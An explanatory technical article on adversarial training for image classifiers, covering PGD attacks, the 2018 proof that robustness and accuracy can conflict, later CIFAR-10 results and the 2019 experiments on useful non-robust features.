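# Robustness versus accuracy: what adversarial training revealed about the features image classifiers use

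## Adversarial training and its measured cost in accuracy

Adversarial training is a method of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not change its output. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, programs (nearly always neural networks) that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". It is the most widely studied defence against such changes, but a network trained this way usually makes more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered pictures. Most people in the field did not expect this side effect, and from 2018 on, attempts to explain it led to an argument about what image classifiers learn from their training data.

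That argument involves three collections of labelled images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes; and ImageNet, which contains far more photographs in a thousand classes. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels on one part of a collection. The network is then tested on the rest. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly.

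### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched numerically for the smallest change that would make it fail. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An ImageNet classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

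Random noise reduces accuracy far less than changes computed to cause errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the MNIST digits, about half were still classified correctly. Their computed changes were roughly sixteen times smaller and reduced accuracy to zero.

With unlimited changes an attacker could turn any picture into any other, so researchers limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. Let δ be the list of changes, one for each pixel value. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is its largest absolute entry, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In the ℓ2 norm, the size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour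 values each, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 1.25. That ℓ2 budget does allow the attacker to switch one value from fully dark to fully bright, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Both norms are convenient approximations, and neither faithfully measures what people notice.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker changes each one within the budget. To measure it, one needs an attack. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it relies on the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker who has the network can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the loss larger. Goodfellow and colleagues took one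 step of size ε in that direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Where a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. (With an ℓ2 budget, shrink the whole change until its length is ε.)
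5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with θ for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and Π for the return to the budget in step 4:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y; θ)) )

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and could change any pixel value by at most 8 levels. Their hardest test used twenty steps.

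PGD can miss adversarial examples, so any robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the true figure. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Some evidence suggests that the bound is not wildly loose. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, and their evidence showed only that an attacker who follows gradients is unlikely to find one.

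### The two losses

Standard training looks for the parameters that make the average loss on unmodified examples as small as possible. Writing D for the distribution that the images and labels come from and E for the average over it, the goal is

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ L(x, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. With Δ for the set of all changes within the budget, the goal becomes

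min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's maximization and the trainer's minimization. It takes a batch of training images and runs PGD on each against the current network. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered images, keeping the original labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The old perturbations are then no longer the worst ones, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. With seven attack steps, each update requires about eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

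Each update in this procedure treats the perturbation as fixed, although the attacker would respond to the update, so the procedure might not reduce the adversarial loss. Danskin's theorem addresses this concern by showing that, under certain conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the inner function at the point where the maximum occurs. Real networks do not meet these conditions because they are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the method therefore rests on experiment, and in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

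### What researchers expected

Practitioners had long used data augmentation, which adds shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of images to the training set. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, and a network trained on both versions usually does better on new cat photos. Adversarial training looks like an extreme form of the same idea. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) expressed ordinary augmentation as the adversarial formula with the maximum replaced by an average over random changes. If random changes help, the most confusing change should help most. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) wrote that many people viewed adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, and pointed out that this view implies a gain in standard accuracy.

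Early results supported this. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues got a small network's test error below 1.2% by adding adversarial examples to its training data, compared with 1.6% using weight decay, a common way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Goodfellow and colleagues cut MNIST error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

The expectation also fit the common view that adversarial examples were defects. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "pockets" of low probability that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Others suspected overfitting, meaning that the network had learned quirks of its training set. There was already evidence against that explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues had found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled a second network trained on entirely different images.

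Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to high input dimension instead. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the change is about 96m, though no pixel changes visibly. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

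Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that earlier work had treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused either by the high dimension of the input space or by statistical fluctuations in the training data. On that view, it is natural to pursue robustness as a goal separate from accuracy, and making a network more robust should not make it less accurate.

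Some results already showed adversarial training lowering accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training with a one-step attack to ImageNet, and accuracy on unmodified images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The loss was small, but the network gained little protection against stronger attacks. An iterated attack still cut its accuracy to 1.5% at the largest perturbation size they tried. Accuracy fell further when Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, which does provide protection. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

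### The measurements of 2018

Tsipras and colleagues studied the loss of accuracy directly. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, and varied both how much the attacker could change each image and the number of training images.

With few training images, adversarially trained networks had higher standard accuracy than networks trained the standard way, as expected if adversarial training acts as data augmentation. The advantage was clear on MNIST and much less clear on the two photograph datasets. As the number of images grew, it shrank and then reversed. On the full datasets, standard accuracy generally fell as the perturbation budget rose.

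The table below gives their CIFAR-10 results on the full training set. Each cell lists standard accuracy, then robust accuracy. "Half and half" means that half the images in each training batch were left unmodified.

| Budget ε | Standard training | Half and half | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 92.20% / 0.99% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 92.20% / 0.08% | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
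| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |
| ℓ2, 20/255 | 92.20% / 45.60% | 92.04% / 83.94% | 91.77% / 84.70% |
| ℓ2, 80/255 | 92.20% / 8.80% | 88.95% / 67.29% | 88.38% / 68.69% |
| ℓ2, 320/255 | 92.20% / 3.30% | 81.74% / 34.45% | 75.75% / 39.76% |

Robust accuracies can be compared within a row but not across rows, because the attacker's budget differs from row to row. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the standard network misclassified every attacked image. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.93% but lowered standard accuracy by 12.6 points. The tradeoff was far better at the smallest ℓ2 budget, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 39 points and lowered standard accuracy by less than half a point.

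MNIST is a partial exception. The network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, scored 99.36%, against 99.31% for the standard network, a difference of five images in the test set of ten thousand. Accuracy fell only when training allowed larger perturbations, reaching 97.37% at 0.3. In these experiments, the loss of accuracy therefore depended on the dataset and on the size of the perturbations allowed.

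These figures are from 2018 and have since improved a good deal. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its standard accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best standard model.

One simple explanation for the loss was that adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues used it, never shows the network an unmodified image. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixing modified and unmodified images, and the half-and-half column shows the results of doing so. At 8/255, the mixture recovered 5.2 points of standard accuracy but lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy. At the largest ℓ2 budget, it gained 6.0 points and lost 5.3, and the exchange was smaller in the other four rows. Mixing changed the balance between standard and robust accuracy but did not improve the trade-off between them.

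Kurakin and colleagues suggested a second, more plausible explanation, which is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, limiting how closely a network can fit its training data. Regularisation helps when data are scarce and overfitting is the main danger, but it hurts when the dataset is large and the network already has difficulty fitting it. This would account for the reversal that Tsipras and colleagues saw as they added images, and it suggests that a larger network would reduce the loss in accuracy. The results partly support this. A deeper ImageNet network lost 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the original. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points, compared with 12.6 for the narrower one of Tsipras and colleagues, although the comparison is rough because these were separate experiments. Neither larger network eliminated the loss.

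If the loss in accuracy is a fault of adversarial training, bigger networks, better attacks during training or more data should eventually remove it. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the loss might instead be a property of the classification task, which no improvement in training could remove, and they proved that such tasks exist. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct for photographs.

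## The 2018 proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and whether it applies to real images

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some tasks force a choice between standard and robust accuracy by constructing one. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, which they call features, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is a strong clue to the label. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a weak clue, drawn independently from N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small and d is large.

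When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average therefore has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

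Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ scores 95% with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1.

Combining x₁ with the weak features hardly helps. The most accurate possible classifier weights each feature by the evidence it carries, and 10,000 weak features together usually outweigh x₁ by about six to one. This classifier has a standard accuracy of about 99.95%, but under the same attack it gets only about 0.6% of inputs right.

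### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, whatever its form or training. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η. For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, which x₁ alone achieves.

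The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features of a +1 input then follow N(−η, 1), exactly the distribution they have in an unattacked −1 input, and no classifier can tell the two cases apart by looking at them. Two probabilities then determine both accuracies:

- A is the probability that the classifier outputs the opposite class when x₁ and the weak features indicate the same one.
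- B is the probability that it outputs the class indicated by x₁ when the weak features indicate the other.

In unattacked inputs the weak features always come from the correct class, and x₁ agrees with them with probability p. The share of errors is

pA + (1 − p)B

Under attack the weak features always come from the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ is still right and conflicts with them, so the classifier is correct if it follows x₁. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong as well, and the classifier is correct only if it contradicts all the evidence. The share of correct answers is

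pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the error expression by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, this is at least as large as the share of correct answers under attack. So if the error is at most δ, that share is at most δp/(1 − p), and a stronger attack could only lower it.

The multiplier is 19 because x₁ conflicts with the weak features in 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones. A classifier that follows x₁ in these conflicts gains 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy it loses.

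More data cannot change this, because the theorem is about the distribution, not a sample from it. The attacker needs to know only the label, so the same altered inputs fool every highly accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this might be why adversarial examples made for one network so often fool another. The result does depend on the size of the attacker's budget. With ε = 0.01 in the worked example, the average stays two standard deviations on the correct side, and the averaging classifier keeps about 97.7% accuracy.

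### Which features training selects

Theorem 2.2 concerns a soft-margin support vector machine trained on these data. This linear classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Its training loss penalises large weights and any input for which the sum does not favour the correct class by a margin of at least 1. The theorem requires p ≤ 0.975 and η ≥ 4/√d, so with 10,000 weak features η must be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the worked example. Standard training then yields over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training at the same ε yields standard and robust accuracy of p, and the robust accuracy stays at p for any ε below 1.

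By symmetry, standard training gives all the weak features equal weight, so they act as one combined feature with mean 4y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that gave x₁ more weight than this combined feature would have an average loss of more than 0.016(1 − p) from the examples where x₁ is wrong. Ignoring x₁ gives an average loss below 0.0004, which is better whenever p ≤ 0.975, so standard training makes little use of this strong feature. In adversarial training, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the margin on average, but the attacker can remove 2η, so the best weight for a weak feature is zero.

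Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. When they used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

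Nobody can list the features of a deep network in this way, so the evidence for these networks is visual. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which pixels affect the output most. This gradient looks like noise to a person in standard networks, but in adversarially trained networks it follows edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

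The researchers also ran PGD with perturbation budgets larger than those used in training, by about eight times for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm and fifty times for ImageNet. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals when the attack targeted a standard network, but often looked like pictures of another class when it targeted a robust one. Blending one of these latter images with its original produced a plausible gradual change from one class to the other.

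Ilyas and colleagues later used a simple model with two normally distributed classes to derive how adversarial training aligns a classifier's gradient with the line between the class means. In this model, a standard classifier gives great weight to any direction in which the data vary little, even if the class means barely differ in that direction. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The classifier's gradient then points along (1, 10), about 79° away from the line between the means. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget has an effect like increasing both variances. Adding 0.3 to each reduces the angle to about 17°.

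These results fit the idea that robust networks use different features, though Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments exploratory. Pictures cannot establish whether the noisy-looking patterns help to classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 by building special training sets.

### Whether photographs resemble the constructed data

The theorem uses data constructed so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, because the feature x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label and an attacker can neutralise every other feature. The theorem does not establish whether photographs share this structure.

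Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images. They searched four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They measured distance in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Closest pair, one test and one training image | Closest pair, both in training set | Usual budget ε |
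|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated in this way. If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so it is classified correctly. For CIFAR-10, the measured distance gives r = 0.106, over three times the usual limit on the size of an attack. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, because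 normal distributions extend without limit and x₁ is noisy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification.

This argument has a gap because the proof requires a minimum distance between all possible images of two classes, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. That difference is large in high dimensions. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the worked example above, it is almost certain that every pair with opposite labels differs by more than 4 in some feature, over sixty times the budget of 0.06. By the nearest-pair test, those data are far better separated than CIFAR-10, yet Theorem 2.1 rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new inputs.

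Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They also trained a network on data that included the CIFAR-10 test images, and it scored 100.00% on those images and 99.99% under attack. This shows that a network can represent a robust classifier for a known set of images, but not that the training set alone is enough to find one.

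Human vision is a better reason to think that such a classifier exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers choose budgets so that people do not notice the changes, which makes a person both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and noted that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. A person might then resemble the classifier that uses only x₁, which is robust but not the most accurate.

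Their second reply was that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks might still get their accuracy from brittle patterns, and would lose some of it when adversarial training takes those patterns away. An example from Ilyas and colleagues illustrates the first part of this. In their two-feature dataset, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds one that is accurate and fragile. Adversarial training finds the perfect one without losing accuracy. So standard training can produce fragile classifiers even when the data contains no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. For accuracy to fall as well, adversarial training must fail to find robust features that are equally good.

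### Learning a robust classifier from limited data

On photographs, adversarial training does seem to fall short of combining accuracy with robustness, much more on new images than on the training set. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially until it classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images both accurately and robustly, but what it learned did not carry over to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

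Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, narrowed these gaps. It worked best with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). The paper splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and boundary errors, where the classifier gets an input right but an attacker can push it over the decision boundary. TRADES adds to the standard loss a penalty, weighted by a number β, for outputs that change under attack. With β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged at 84.7%, still nine points below standard training.

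Raghunathan and colleagues showed that limited data can produce a tradeoff even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust. Their example predicts a number as a weighted sum of three inputs, where the first two true weights are 1 and 0. A single training example, (0, 0, 1), determines the third weight, and a method that prefers small weights sets the other two to 0. If the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) is added, the method sets the first two weights to ½ each, which brings the first closer to its true value but moves the second away from its own. Predictions get worse overall if the second input has a mean square more than three times that of the first. Perturbed training images can do the same kind of harm even though every label is correct. The harm disappears once there are enough data to determine all the weights.

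Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. This seems to contradict the 2018 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training images but reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbation budgets, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. The two results may be parts of one such curve, but none of these experiments traced the whole curve on photographs.

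Their remedy was robust self-training. A standard network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original images together. They proved that in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher standard error than standard training, and its robust error equals its standard error. With 500,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10, and a budget of 8/255, the results were:

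| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images raised both the standard and the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. They also helped the standard network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same images. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and by 4.6 points with them. The loss also depends on what the attacker may do. When the attacker could only rotate and shift images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

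### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

Later work used more training data, much of it synthetic. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a fixed group of attacks called AutoAttack and also records any stronger attack that later succeeds. For perturbations of up to 8/255, it lists the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% standard and 44.04% robust accuracy. Its top entry, at 93.68% and 73.71%, is a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained with 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The model that Bunzel's 2026 survey ranks highest, at 75.28% robust accuracy, is second on RobustBench because an attack adapted to it lowered that figure to 73.10%.

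Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, went further, reaching 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy. They trained a transformer, which needs a lot of data, on 50 million images from a generative model. In a smaller experiment, they varied only the share of generated images. Standard accuracy rose from 77.2% with only CIFAR-10's own training images to 94.4% when nine in ten images were generated, and robust accuracy rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. A larger network and longer training raised both further. In their runs, raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 lowered both accuracies, so there was no trade-off between them in that range.

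The network of Wu and colleagues is at least as accurate on ordinary images as the ordinary standard network on RobustBench, which has 94.78% standard accuracy. But standard networks have also improved. The best in Bunzel's survey is at about 99.5%, almost four points above the network of Wu and colleagues. In 2018, robust training lowered accuracy by 7.9 points. These networks differ in size and training data, so the comparison is rough. Still, since the loss shrank this much with more data and computation, most of it was not the kind described in Theorem 2.1.

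Some conflict may remain at this budget however the network is trained. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, data and the quality of synthetic images, and their trend levels off near 90%. They also showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. In this small study, average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and every participant's fell by at least 21%. So changes of 8/255 can alter what a person sees, which the distances between CIFAR-10 images gave no reason to expect. From the answers, they classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. The other 1,902, about a fifth of the test set, are still errors by the network.

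## The 2019 experiments on useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training data to test whether the noisy-looking patterns help a network classify new photographs. One dataset kept mainly the patterns that a robust network uses. In two others, nearly every picture looked mislabelled, and small perturbations were the main correct guide to the label.

### What counts as a useful or robust feature

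Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, and they consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if its correlation with the label is at least ρ:

E_(x,y)∼D [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

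A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation stays at γ or above when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

E_(x,y)∼D [ inf_(δ∈Δ) y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make the feature's average correlation with the label negative.

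The data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed contain both kinds of feature. In the worked example above, x₁ has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower it only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, scaled to variance one, has a correlation of 0.95, and the same attacker can lower it to −0.95.

The definition also covers some features that it should probably exclude. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that mixing a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one can produce a "useful non-robust" feature. Suppose one input value always equals the label and another is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Multiplying the noise by 100, adding it to the first value and scaling the sum to variance one gives a feature with a correlation of 0.71 with the label, all of it due to the robust first value.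 An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 can push that correlation to −0.71, almost entirely by changing the noise.

Goh also looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the images vary. The fragile directions were also less useful. Goh found a feature that was both useful and fragile only by adding many weak, fragile directions together, much as in the data of Tsipras and colleagues. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called Ilyas and colleagues' definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that the definition does not fully match the intuitive idea, but argued that their experiments support a stronger claim than it can express.

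### A training set made from a robust network's features

The first experiment asks whether standard training can produce a robust network when the training images contain mainly robust features. Nobody can edit such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and the numbers that feed into it are the network's representation of the image, written g(x). They treated these numbers as the features that the network uses, and built the new dataset as follows:

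1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, say a frog, and pick a second training image at random, say a truck.
3. Starting from the truck, change the pixels by gradient descent to make the distance ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the image under construction. This takes 1,000 steps.
4. Store x_r with the label "frog", and repeat for every training image.

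The starting image is chosen at random so that any feature the robust network ignores has no connection with the label "frog". Such features should keep the values they had in the truck picture. This assumes that the descent does not change these features, and Ilyas and colleagues could not check that directly.

They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on the ordinary test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a standard network's representation.

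| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset gave a robust accuracy of 48.20% at the smaller budget, over ten times the figure for the original images. Longer attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, did not lower it. The control dataset rules out the procedure itself as the cause of the robustness. Its images mostly resemble the random pictures they started from and so look mislabelled, yet a network trained on them classifies 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

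In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that no component of standard training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes networks fragile regardless of the data, because the new networks had all the usual components and still gained some robustness.

Networks trained on the rebuilt images gained much less robustness than adversarial training provides. Part of the shortfall comes from poor generalisation and part from differences between rebuilt and real images. At the smaller perturbation budget, the network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

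Later work with the ℓ∞ norm found even weaker protection. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports that networks trained on an ℓ∞ version of the dataset resisted PGD but failed against AutoAttack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

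To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the representation of the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset. The new images resembled their starting pictures, as images made with a standard network do. This suggests that the network had learned fragile features, and that the robust dataset still contained them. They propose that a robust network's features are partly built out of fragile ones, so a new network can learn the fragile parts again. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the training images affect robustness, but it does not cleanly separate robust features from fragile ones.

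### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues made two datasets from CIFAR-10, using this procedure:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. For the random-target dataset, draw t at random from the ten classes. For the shifted-label dataset, take the class after the image's own, with the first class following the last.
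3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Store the altered image with the label t, and discard the original label.

In the random-target dataset, a photograph of a dog might get the target "cat". PGD then changes the pixels until the network's output is "cat", and the picture goes into the dataset with that label. A person still sees a dog, because a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by only about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Other dogs receive other labels, so the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting its label.

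In the shifted-label dataset, every dog picture is labelled "frog", because frog follows dog in CIFAR-10's list of classes, and every deer picture is labelled "dog". The visible content still predicts the label perfectly, but a new network that learned from it what dogs look like would call them frogs and score close to zero on the ordinary test set. The network can learn to recognise real dogs correctly only from the faint perturbation towards "dog" in the deer pictures.

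Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on both datasets in the standard way and tested them on unmodified images with their true labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, the nine-class version that Tsipras and colleagues had used.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

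Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are less impressive than they look, because dog breeds make up 118 of its 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58%. But a network could not learn to do this from the labels, because "dog" is no more common than any other class in the random-target data, and nearly all the dogs in the shifted-label data carry another label.

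These results are evidence against the view that adversarial examples exploit only accidents of one network. A second network trained on such accidents would learn them, but they would not help it classify unmodified photographs. To check that the results did not depend on quirks of the CIFAR-10 test set, Ilyas and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of images. Accuracy on that set was 55% after training on the random-target data and 44% after training on the shifted-label data.

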